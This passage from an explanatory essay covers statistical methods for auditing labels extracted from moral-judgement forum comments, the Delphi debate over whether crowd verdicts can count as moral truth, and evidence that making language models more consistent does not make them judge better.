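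The audit's evidence is weakest for INFO. About 497 of the 625 comments remain after the unsuitable ones are removed. INFO makes up 2.1% of judgements, so a simple random sample of this size should contain only about ten INFO comments. The published scores suggest there were a few more. The smallest whole numbers that fit those scores are 18 INFO comments, of which the program found 14, and 15 comments extracted as INFO, of which 14 were correct. With those counts, the interval for recall runs from 55% to 91%, so the program might miss as few as one INFO comment in eleven or as many as nearly half. For NTA, with about 270 comments, the interval is 91% to 96%.

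*Morality in The Mundane* (2023) describes a larger collection from the same forum, with verdicts extracted from 10.3 million top-level comments. Its researchers checked a random sample of 500 items and found 5% false positives and 6% false negatives. That sample is large enough to estimate the overall rates, but the paper doesn't break the errors down by verdict, so readers can't tell whether they are concentrated in the rarer verdicts.

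### Checking more of the rare verdicts

Stratified sampling solves this problem by dividing the items into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The team has to form the groups from something it already knows, such as the verdict the program extracted. For example, the team could check 100 comments for each of the five verdicts and another 100 in which the program found no code. It would then have 100 comments labelled INFO to check instead of about ten.

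The results then need reweighting, because INFO would otherwise count for a sixth of the dataset. If stratum *b* contains *N*_b items and the checkers find a share *p̂*_b of its sample correct, the overall share is

Σ *N*_b *p̂*_b / Σ *N*_b.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) uses this formula to combine checks of face recognition data from six strata.

Reweighting can change the result completely. Suppose a program labels 200 of 10,000 comments as INFO, and a team checks 100 of these and 100 of the rest:

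| | Labelled INFO | Not labelled INFO |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the dataset | 200 | 9,800 |
| Comments checked | 100 | 100 |
| Really INFO, among those checked | 93 | 1 |
| Really INFO, estimated for the dataset | 186 | 98 |

The program's recall is 186/(186 + 98), or about 65%. Without reweighting, it would appear to be 93/94, or 99%.

This estimate depends heavily on the single INFO comment that the checkers found in the second group. If they had found none, estimated recall would be 100%, and if they had found two, it would be 49%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar problem. The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark, but found too few real violations to estimate precisely how many their scanner caught.

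Checking more items where missed ones are likely to be improves the estimate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, oversampled reports to which its model gave a probability between 0.30 and 0.95 and took only 25 from those below 0.30. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured the benefit of such a design for finding paragraphs about wages. It sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of model scores and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under simple random sampling. For forum comments, a team could oversample those that ask the poster a question but have no INFO label.

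The best division of effort depends on what the team wants to know. For the most precise overall error rate, it should check a number of items in each stratum proportional to

*N*_b √(*e*_b(1 − *e*_b)),

where *e*_b is the stratum's expected error rate. This is known as Neyman allocation. It gives small strata few checks, so a team that also cares about rare categories should set a minimum for each. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a dataset that attributes malware to hacking groups, has an audit of this kind. Its researchers checked every sample from groups with fewer than five and 8% of those from groups with more than 500.

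### Correcting a total for known errors

An audit can also improve an estimate of how common something is in the dataset. Suppose a classifier marks 10% of comments as uncertain. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it recognises 90% of the comments that really are uncertain. Its specificity is 95%, so it wrongly marks 5% of the others. As with the certainty labels discussed earlier, a true share of *p* would appear as 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.10 and solving for *p* gives

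*p* = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 5.9%.

In a dataset of 10,000 comments, about 588 would really be uncertain. The classifier would mark 1,000 comments as uncertain, 529 of them correctly and 471 wrongly. Almost half of its marks would therefore be wrong, although both of its accuracy figures sound high.

This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper in epidemiology, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for results that language models have graded. In general,

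true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates that go into it. If the 95% specificity came from 95 correct answers out of 100, the true specificity could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. At 98%, the corrected share would be 9.1%, and at 89% it would be below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity estimate for one film catalogue relied on just three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

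The correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator of the formula, known as Youden's *J*. In the example, *J* is 0.85. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, *J* would be 0.2, and a one-percentage-point error in the observed share would become a five-point error in the corrected share.

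A check with low sensitivity can miss most of the defects it is meant to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) considers an automated check that finds only about 20% of a chatbot's defects. If the check flags 10% of cases with no false alarms, the true defect rate is about 50%. The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, because its 20% figure is the share of defect types found, not the share of defective cases.

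Correcting results for one set of texts with error rates from another is also risky. Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to test questions and found that the graders' accuracy depended on which model's answers they were grading. On biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A similar error could occur if researchers measured a classifier's errors on NTA comments and used them to correct its results for YTA comments.

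*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles these uncertainties well. The researchers estimated how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. They recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying both the papers and the error rates, so the final interval reflects uncertainty in both. They acknowledge that their checked sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, so they had to assume the same error rates for those pairs.

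### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set of model labels. It takes the model's average over the large set and subtracts the model's average error on the small one:

*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x̃*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *y*ⱼ].

Here *N* is the number of items with only a model label, and *n* is the number that also have a human label. The model's label for item *x* is *f*(*x*), and the human label is *y*.

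Suppose a model labels 50,000 comments from a forum and classifies 80% of them as certain. People label another 500 comments from the forum, chosen at random, and classify 75% of them as certain, while the model classifies 81% of the same 500 as certain. The model's figure is 6 percentage points too high on these 500 comments, so the estimate for the forum is 80 − 6 = 74%.

The 95% interval is

*θ̂* ± 1.96 √(*σ*²(*f* − *y*)/*n* + *σ*²(*f*)/*N*),

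where *σ*² is the variance. If the model and the people disagree on 50 of the 500 comments, the margin is about 2.7 percentage points. With the human labels alone, it would be 3.8 points. The model labels therefore make 500 human labels about as informative as 960.

The method works even if the model is biased, because the subtraction removes the bias on average. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula to estimate averages and call it the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

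A poor model can still make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the model's labels by a number *λ*, chosen from the data. When *λ* is 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and when it is 1, the estimate uses the original formula. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the intervals may not improve on those from human labels alone when the sample is small, because choosing *λ* adds error of its own. This contradicts the claim in *PPI++* that they always improve. As a rule of thumb, the method helps only if the correlation between model and human labels exceeds 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for 20 human labels and 0.14 for 100.

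According to Fiedler, PPI++ deteriorates less than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the model is weak. However, it generally needs a new human-labelled sample for each set of texts.

Researchers have recently tried to get more from each human label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for every category, instead of only the most likely category, can make later estimates more precise. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels to collect.

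Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, choose which items people should check as the labels come in. Their method is more likely to select an item when the human answer is hard to predict, and it weights each checked item by one divided by its chance of selection. An item with a 20% chance counts as five. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, the method's intervals remain valid if researchers keep looking at the results and stop once the intervals are precise enough.

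In a test on votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. But a simple random sample needs at most 384 labels for an ordinary 95% interval of that width, so a team that can fix its sample size in advance may be better off with the simpler method.

All these methods correct totals but leave individual labels unchanged. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points even though 24 labels were wrong. A corrected total is enough for a claim about how often commenters sound certain, but it doesn't fix the wrong labels in a benchmark that scores a model against each one.

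### Averages for different groups

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) object that these corrections assume a single right answer for each item. They instead estimate a separate average for each demographic group, such as the average offensiveness rating that people over 50 would give a set of Reddit comments. Their method collects more human labels from groups whose answers the model predicts badly.

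This method reduced the average error on politeness ratings for people over 50 from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, compared with standard prediction-powered inference. Across all age groups, though, the average error rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points. Some loss elsewhere is unsurprising, because the method gave the older group more labels from a fixed budget. The samples were also very small, with an average of about 12 labels from people over 50 instead of 9.

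A similar approach could estimate how often women and men on the forum would judge that a poster was not in the wrong. But it would require a record of which group each human label came from, and Scruples stores only the total number of votes for each label.

### What the checkers were asked

Rosenbusch notes that checking a model's annotations doesn't reveal relevant actions that the model left out. Similarly, checking only the forum comments that a program kept doesn't reveal the ones it wrongly discarded. The extraction rules in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) discarded 15% of 8.2 million comments, about half of those because they had more downvotes than upvotes. Unpopular verdicts are presumably overrepresented among the discarded comments. An audit of the remaining comments could find every one correctly labelled and still miss this bias. Lourie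 and colleagues could measure recall because their sample included comments that their program had rejected.

The error rate also depends on which definition the checkers use. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including terrorism and hate speech. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while rewording the same definition changed 1.4% to 22.2%. The 61.0% is a special case, because the model gave nearly every text the same label under most of the definitions. But in every comparison, switching definitions changed more labels than rewording did.

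An audit of certainty labels has the same problem. A checker who thinks anger is a sign of certainty will accept labels that another checker rejects, so auditors should publish the definition along with the error rate. Mamaev and colleagues add that some texts don't contain the information a definition requires. Checkers then need an option such as "can't tell", or they will have to guess.

With moral verdicts, a checker may disagree with a correct label. Suppose a forum splits 60–40 on each of 100 stories, and every majority label is correct. A checker picked at random from the forum would disagree with about 40 of the labels. Reporting this as a 40% error rate would be a mistake, because the checker has only added one more opinion to each story.

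An audit should therefore report the exact question it put to its checkers. The same result, 95% agreement with the labels, could mean very different things:

| Question to the checkers | What 95% agreement would show |
|---|---|
| Which verdict does this comment give? | The program reads comments well |
| Is this label reasonable? | Few labels are clearly wrong, though others might be equally reasonable |
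| Which verdict would most forum members give? | The labels match what the checkers believe about the forum |
| Did the poster do something wrong? | The checkers mostly share the forum's moral views |

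## Whether a crowd's verdict can count as a moral truth

Checkers who agree with a forum's labels 95% of the time may share the forum's mistakes. A public argument over whether a crowd's moral verdicts can be trusted began in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online. Delphi had learned from the pooled crowd judgements in the Commonsense Norm Bank. Visitors typed in an action, and it replied with a short verdict such as "It's rude".

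### The dispute over Delphi

Many of Delphi's verdicts were absurd. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got racist and sexist answers, and within days the site had a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, report that it judged practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and genocide okay "if it creates jobs".

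Talat, Blix and colleagues raised an objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that would apply even to a model that predicted opinion perfectly, and they developed it in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). The training data record that certain crowd workers called certain actions rude. When a user asks about a new action, the model answers "It's rude" without mentioning the workers. To call an action wrong or rude is to say how people ought to behave, so the answer is a prescription, whatever the builders intended. The model therefore turns a description of the workers' opinions into a prescription without any argument that the workers were right.

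In the 2021 version, three of Delphi's creators marked some of its answers as approximately correct, including the advice not to drink coffee while pregnant. If Delphi only predicts opinion, the way to check that answer is to ask people what they think. The three were judging the advice itself, unless they were guessing what most people would say.

Jiang and colleagues reply that researchers can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has asked people about moral questions since 1981 and publishes the most common answers by country, and nobody thinks its staff are telling people how to behave. Delphi's answers can be read in the same way. Claiming that people should follow them requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer.

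This is a fair defence of the builders' intentions, but a survey report also includes who answered and how they divided, and "It's rude" leaves out both. If Delphi had output "about 80% of American crowd workers would call this rude", the comparison with a survey would be much closer, and users would know that about one worker in five disagreed.

One of Delphi's own tests shows how easily descriptive and moral readings get mixed up. Jiang and colleagues gave it about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property" and counted any disagreement in its output as bias. The disagreement rate was 1.3%, but only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right. The first wording can be read as a claim about the world as it is, where some people are denied their rights, so a "no" might be an accurate report of injustice.

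### What changed in the published version

In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements "of US participants", and add that most of the crowd workers were educated and white. In the 2022 preprint, they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. They now describe that figure as how often its predictions match the crowd workers' labels, although they still write that rival models make "correct predictions". They have also removed the preprint's section of replies to critics. They write that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions, and leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor should.

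These changes address much of the criticism of what the researchers claimed for Delphi, but its answers still take the form "It is rude".

The critics also object that some of the answers aren't about morality. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. The journal version defends collecting a broad range of judgements by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. That is a reasonable ground for including judgements about rudeness, but not the one about soy milk, because drinking it doesn't break a social convention either.

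Researchers also disagree about whether contradictory labels are a problem. Talat and colleagues argue that a survey should find conflicting judgements, but that nobody can act on a moral code that contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues call this philosophically mistaken, because consistent principles can come from inconsistent starting points. In reflective equilibrium, a philosopher compares judgements about cases with general principles and revises whichever seems less convincing, repeating this until they fit. For example, someone who thinks that reading a partner's messages is always wrong, but that a worried parent may read a teenager's, would ask what makes the cases different and might give up one of the two judgements.

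Jiang and colleagues are right that conflicting inputs aren't an obstacle in principle. But they concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts this way, and the drum verdicts suggest it often doesn't resolve them at all.

The approach behind the Norm Bank comes from John Rawls, whose 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" proposed looking for principles that would account for people's judgements about many cases. Rawls required the judges to be reasonable, well informed and able to imagine other people's interests, and he counted only judgements they made carefully, with nothing to gain. Nobody screened the Norm Bank's crowd workers for these qualities. The journal version of the Norm Bank paper mentions critics' doubts about the competence of such judges, and answers that these methods reliably describe patterns of moral judgement. That is enough for a descriptive claim,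 but Rawls required the qualifications because he also hoped to justify principles.

### The jury theorem

Both sides of the dispute use examples of crowds estimating a quantity. Talat and colleagues recall a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. Jiang and colleagues mention guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, and suggest that someone who believes in objective moral truths could hope that averaging people's judgements leads towards those truths. They take no position on whether it does.

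The best argument for that hope is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number *n* of people vote, each is right with probability *p*, and whether one person is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority is then right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

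With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is 55.55, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. A correct majority needs 51 votes, which is about one standard deviation below the expected number (counting from 50.5, since votes are whole numbers). The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, compared with 55% for each voter.

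| Voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column shows the same mechanism in reverse. If people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

The main problems are the assumptions about independence and competence, not having more than two verdicts to choose from. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular of several answers will also tend to be correct, provided each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any other single one.

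### Why independence is doubtful

Commenters can read earlier verdicts, and in the MORALMOMENTS experiment, seeing other people's verdicts changed some judgements. But even people who never see each other's answers may not judge independently, because they may share blind spots.

Suppose that on half of all moral questions people have a sound instinct, and each is right 70% of the time. On the other half they share a prejudice, and each is right only 40% of the time. Each person is then right 55% of the time overall, as in the table. A majority of 101 people is almost always right on the first half but right only about 2% of the time on the second. Overall the majority is right 51% of the time, which makes it less reliable than one person picked from the crowd.

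The philosopher Franz Dietrich made the general point in his 2008 paper "The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified". If we average over many questions, it may be plausible that people are usually right, but their votes are not independent, because they go wrong on the same questions. Votes on a single fixed question may well be independent, but then we can no longer assume that people are more likely than not to answer it correctly.

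Shared information creates a similar limit. In 2004 Dietrich and List analysed a jury whose members all see the same evidence. However large the jury, its majority can't be more reliable than the best possible reading of that evidence. Forum members likewise judge a quarrel from one person's account. If one account in ten leaves out a fact that would reverse the verdict, even ten thousand excellent judges will be wrong about who was at fault in a tenth of the quarrels.

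### Why nobody can measure competence

To measure how often forum members are right about moral questions, we would need a set of moral questions with known answers, just as we need an ox's actual weight to check people's guesses about it. We can weigh the ox on a scale, but if we had a way of getting the moral answers, we would have little need for the forum's judgements.

The votes don't show how often each person is right, and without knowing that, we can't tell which verdict they support. Suppose 60 people say a poster did nothing wrong and 41 disagree. If each person is right 55% of the time and the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the poster did nothing wrong are (0.55/0.45)^(60 − 41), or about 45 to 1. If each person is right only 45% of the time, the odds are about 45 to 1 that the poster did something wrong.

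Moral questions such as whether slavery was wrong count as settled largely because nearly everyone now agrees about them, so a modern crowd is bound to do well if researchers test it on them. A crowd from a slaveholding society might have done badly on the same test while being just as confident. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that what everyone believes in one age can look absurd in the next. They also note that in some parts of Europe today, a majority of people hold prejudiced views about Roma.

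Crowds can also be worth trusting in some cases because forum members usually have no stake in the quarrel, and most have had flatmates, relatives and unwanted visitors of their own. They are therefore plausibly better than a coin toss at judging whether closing the door was rude. But this argument rests on a judgement about the commenters and the topic, and anyone who relies on it should say so. It would not extend to a question about a group that most of the commenters have never met and tend to dislike.

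### What would make a verdict true

The argument so far depends on the assumption that there is a correct answer for the crowd to find. Philosophers disagree about whether there is one, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately leave the question open. The table applies four of the main positions to the householder who closed the door on a salesperson.

| Position | What would make it true that the householder acted wrongly | What the seven votes for the householder add |
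|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Facts that hold whatever anyone thinks | Evidence, if the commenters tend to be right |
| Relativism | The norms of some group or society | Better evidence, if the commenters belong to that group and apply its norms well |
| Constructivism | Principles that people would reach by reasoning consistently from their own point of view | Material for that reasoning |
| Error theory | Nothing, because moral claims presuppose objective values that don't exist | Information about opinion |

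For a moral realist, crowd labels are at best like readings from an instrument of unknown accuracy. Some realists, such as Richard Boyd, think moral inquiry is similar to natural science. On that view, the labels are worth collecting to help build a theory that can then be used to correct them. According to the error theory J. L. Mackie defended in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), there are no objective moral truths for any set of labels to record.

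Relativism seems to offer the best case for treating a community's verdict as the truth. If "wrong" means "against our norms", a community is surely a good authority on its norms, but the majority in a thread may still misapply them. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman tied moral judgements to an implicit agreement between people, and the parties to an agreement can misjudge what it requires in a particular case.

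Relativists also have to say which group counts. The householder may belong to a neighbourhood, a church and a country with different views on how to treat strangers, and may have no tie to the forum beyond one post. A cruder relativism, on which "wrong" just means "condemned by the majority here", would make the votes decisive, but it would also make the first people to condemn a popular injustice mistaken by definition until a majority agreed with them.

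Other philosophers hold that the truth may be out of reach, or at least unavailable for scoring. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, argues that many moral questions have no single correct answer to score against, because reasonable people often disagree for good reasons. Yet 52 of the 69 papers it surveys compare models' verdicts with some reference answer, and only ten assess whether a verdict falls within the range that a reasonable person could accept.

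Reasonable disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since historians reasonably disagree about events that happened only one way. But it is a good reason not to mark a model wrong for siding with the seven commenters in the cheating story instead of the eight. Scoring models on whether their answers are reasonable would avoid this, but it would require a new judgement about which answers are reasonable.

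### Crowds as a source of legitimacy

Some people value majority decisions for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that when people must act together and can't agree, a vote respects them by giving each an equal say. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a fair procedure should also tend to reach better decisions than chance would, though he doubts that the jury theorem can show that it does.

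This could be a good reason to let a crowd decide some things. If a library's users vote to ban phone calls, the ban has some authority even over those who voted against it. But they can obey the ban and still call it a bad rule, because a fair vote settles what the library will do, not whether the rule is good. A label backed by such a vote should therefore read "what the group decided".

Forum verdicts lack most of what makes a vote legitimate. Commenters who told a stranger what they thought of closing the door on a salesperson were not asked how software should judge such cases, and salespeople had no special chance to take part. Talat and colleagues call this kind of appeal to the majority "populism without democracy", because it gives no one a way to take part or argue back. They also worry about who would be accountable for a verdict. A crowd worker can explain, defend or withdraw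 a judgement, but Delphi combines thousands of these judgements into new ones that no worker made and no one in particular is responsible for.

### Which labels suit which purpose

If crowd opinion can't serve as moral truth, researchers need other ways to evaluate models. Clausen and colleagues compare four sources of labels for six purposes. In the table, "yes" means a source is well suited to the purpose, and "partly" means it is suitable only under certain conditions.

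| Purpose | Web, including forums | Laypeople | Scholars | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model applies a stated moral theory | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Measuring certainty by agreement between theories | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Comparing a model with human opinion | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Placing a model in a psychological scheme, such as moral foundations | No | No | Partly | No |
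| Measuring certainty by agreement between people | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Testing whether a verdict survives rewording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the six purposes, forum data are clearly suitable only for testing whether rewording changes a model's answers. That test compares the answers with each other, so it doesn't need a correct label. None of the six purposes is to find out whether a verdict is right. Clausen and colleagues also recommend more modest terms, such as "agreement" instead of "accuracy" when the standard is human opinion.

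### Better samples and corrected crowds

A survey with a representative sample is the most direct improvement on a forum. It has a defined population and records details of who gave each answer. Established questionnaires also exist in professional translations, so researchers can compare countries. Survey answers have their own biases, since people may give an interviewer the answer that sounds respectable. Clausen and colleagues also stress that even perfect representation wouldn't make the answers morally correct. For example, if most people in a country are prejudiced against Roma, a representative survey would reflect that prejudice.

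Researchers can instead correct the crowd where they think it is wrong. In one of two attempts at this, Jiang and colleagues built Delphi+. They took about 78,000 questions that visitors had asked Delphi, many about race, gender or other identities, and had at least three crowd workers review each answer. After the model was trained on the results, its disagreement with the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The new labels still came from a crowd, but the researchers chose which topics needed more of them.

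The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, gives moral rules a direct role. It works in four steps:

1. It rephrases the action and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "saving your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part, together with verdicts from ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed, such as "do not kill".
3. It marks every pair of verdicts that contradict each other.
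4. A solver program looks for the most consistent set of verdicts and derives a final answer from it.

Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally charged questions that visitors had designed to trip Delphi up, and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The loss is hard to interpret because agreement with the Norm Bank's crowd judgements should fall when a rule overrides a crowd's prejudice, but it also falls when a rule is too crude for the case. Distinguishing the two requires a judgement about which verdicts are right.

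Correction also weakens the comparison with the World Values Survey. A polling company that adjusted its results towards what its staff thought just would no longer be reporting public opinion. Correction may well be the better choice for a system that people will consult, and it gives critics something definite to argue with, since anyone can read Gert's rules. But its builders can't also say that the system merely describes what people think.

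### Labels from a moral theory

Scholars can avoid relying on opinion by deriving labels from a stated theory. They might tell a model to judge as a utilitarian would, then check whether its verdicts follow from utilitarianism. This lets them mark verdicts as correct or incorrect without assuming that the theory is true. Clausen and colleagues cite work by Rao and colleagues in which models followed such instructions less consistently when the policy they were given conflicted with Western values.

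Labels derived from a moral theory are only as definite as the theory. In the cheating story, a utilitarian has to know whether the wife would be better off if she found out, and the post doesn't include that information. Other theories may give a different answer, and the label can't settle which theory to follow. Clausen and colleagues also warn against having crowd workers derive the labels, as happened with ETHICS.

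Where theories disagree, researchers can check whether the model is suitably uncertain. They can do the same where people disagree. A common measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the model's answers that give verdict *j*. A model that gives two verdicts equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives the same verdict 90% of the time has 0.47. For the cheating story, where the commenters split 8–7, something close to 1 would match the division of opinion.

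Expressing uncertainty on questions that divide people is useful in a model, if only because users are then less likely to mistake one side's view for the settled answer. But a model perfectly matched to opinion in a slaveholding society would have rated slavery acceptable with high confidence. Agreement between moral theories is somewhat better evidence of moral truth than popular opinion, because each theory comes with reasons. The theories in these datasets come almost entirely from Western philosophy, though, and may share assumptions that people from other traditions would reject.

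### Consistent and wrong

Testing for consistency looks attractive because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If a model labels closing the door as acceptable, then labels it as wrong when the same story is reworded, it has made an error whichever label is correct.

Testing a model with reworded questions puts a minimum on its errors but no maximum. Suppose each question has one right answer out of two, however it is worded, and the model reverses its verdict on 10% of questions when they are reworded. Each reversal includes exactly one wrong answer, so at least 5% of its answers across both wordings are wrong. If it never reverses a verdict, the minimum is zero, but it could still be wrong every time. For example, a model that always sided with the person telling the story would pass the test, even if that person was often in the wrong.

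*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, October 2026) shows that this is a practical problem. The researchers trained a small language model to argue well about moral dilemmas, in the hope that it would also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties as they had encoded them. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the better argument in each pair. Training rewarded the kinds of answers that won.

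They then tested the model on material it hadn't trained on:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model's verdicts much more consistent when the options were swapped, but didn't improve its judgement on any of the other three tests. A simpler method, putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, had an even more uneven effect. The model reversed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the options were swapped, but accepted the user's framing 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model that has to reach a verdict tends to take its premises from the user's question because those are the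 easiest to find.

The fable scores are the least convincing part of this evidence. Each fable has a single reference moral, which is itself only a label, and a lower score may mean that the model understands stories less well. The result about who tells the story matters more for advice. When the two parties to a quarrel each told their side, the model often sided with both. In the door case, that would mean telling the householder that closing the door was fine and the salesperson that it was rude. Swapping the order of the options can't reveal this inconsistency, so a better test would reword each story and also retell it from the other side.

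De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model and ran each version of the training only once. Two variants, one using artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, likewise made its answers steadier without improving its judgement. Larger models might behave differently, but this case shows that a model can become more consistent without judging any better. The training would have looked successful on a benchmark that measured only consistency under reordering.

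## What agreement with the crowd shows about a model

A model can be perfectly consistent and still judge badly, so most studies measure its agreement with the crowd rather than its consistency. This score shows how well the model predicts the crowd's labels, and it measures moral judgement only to the extent that those labels are right.

Agreement with the forum is an indirect test even of whether a model can predict the forum's verdicts, because researchers generally ask for the model's own verdict and score it against the forum's. Li and colleagues, for instance, told their models to act as "an impartial evaluator" and decide whether the poster had behaved badly. A model might be able to predict that the forum will condemn a poster and still answer that the poster did nothing wrong. Researchers would need to ask for both answers to tell whether the model had misjudged the forum or disagreed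 with it.

### How closely models match a divided forum

Russo and colleagues compared ten language models with the forum on the 1,618 dilemmas of the Moral Dilemma Dataset, measuring the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers. The GPT models came closest, with an average gap of 0.25. Pooling answers from all the models reduced the gap to 0.22.

The models matched commenters well when more than 90% of commenters agreed, and less well as consensus fell. In the most divided dilemmas, the difference was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the pool. If commenters split evenly, a difference of 0.34 means the model gives one of the two verdicts 84% of the time.

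To see what these figures are worth, imagine two simple programs. One ignores the story and always divides its answers evenly. The other somehow knows the majority verdict and gives it every time. Russo and colleagues sorted their dilemmas into five bands of almost equal size, so it is easy to estimate how the programs would score:

| Commenters on the larger side | Always an even split | Always the majority verdict |
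|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 60–70% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 90–100% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both programs match the GPT models' average, so we can learn very little from the average. We can learn more from the breakdown by band, where the models behave like a weaker version of the second program, settling on one answer and mostly repeating it. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo and colleagues add that this answer was usually "acceptable". A person who answered the same question 32 times would probably repeat themselves too, so the poor match in divided cases is not evidence that the models misread those stories.

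The match improved when the researchers drew a few values for each answer from those commenters often mention in dilemmas on the same topic, and told the model to judge by them. The average difference fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on 300 new dilemmas from 0.24 to 0.11. Variety alone doesn't seem to explain this, because values drawn in the same way from moral foundations theory brought no improvement. The result shows that a model can apply the community's values when someone supplies them, but not that it would weigh them that way unprompted.

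Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the stories, which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten without the forum's language. The prompt then asked about "the main actor's behavior". In one retelling, a 16-year-old cashier breaks a shop rule she has never heard of, and her sister, a supervisor, files a disciplinary report. The text doesn't identify the original poster. If the commenters were judging the cashier and a model judged the supervisor, their answers would differ even if both blamed the same sister.

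### Agreement with a single verdict

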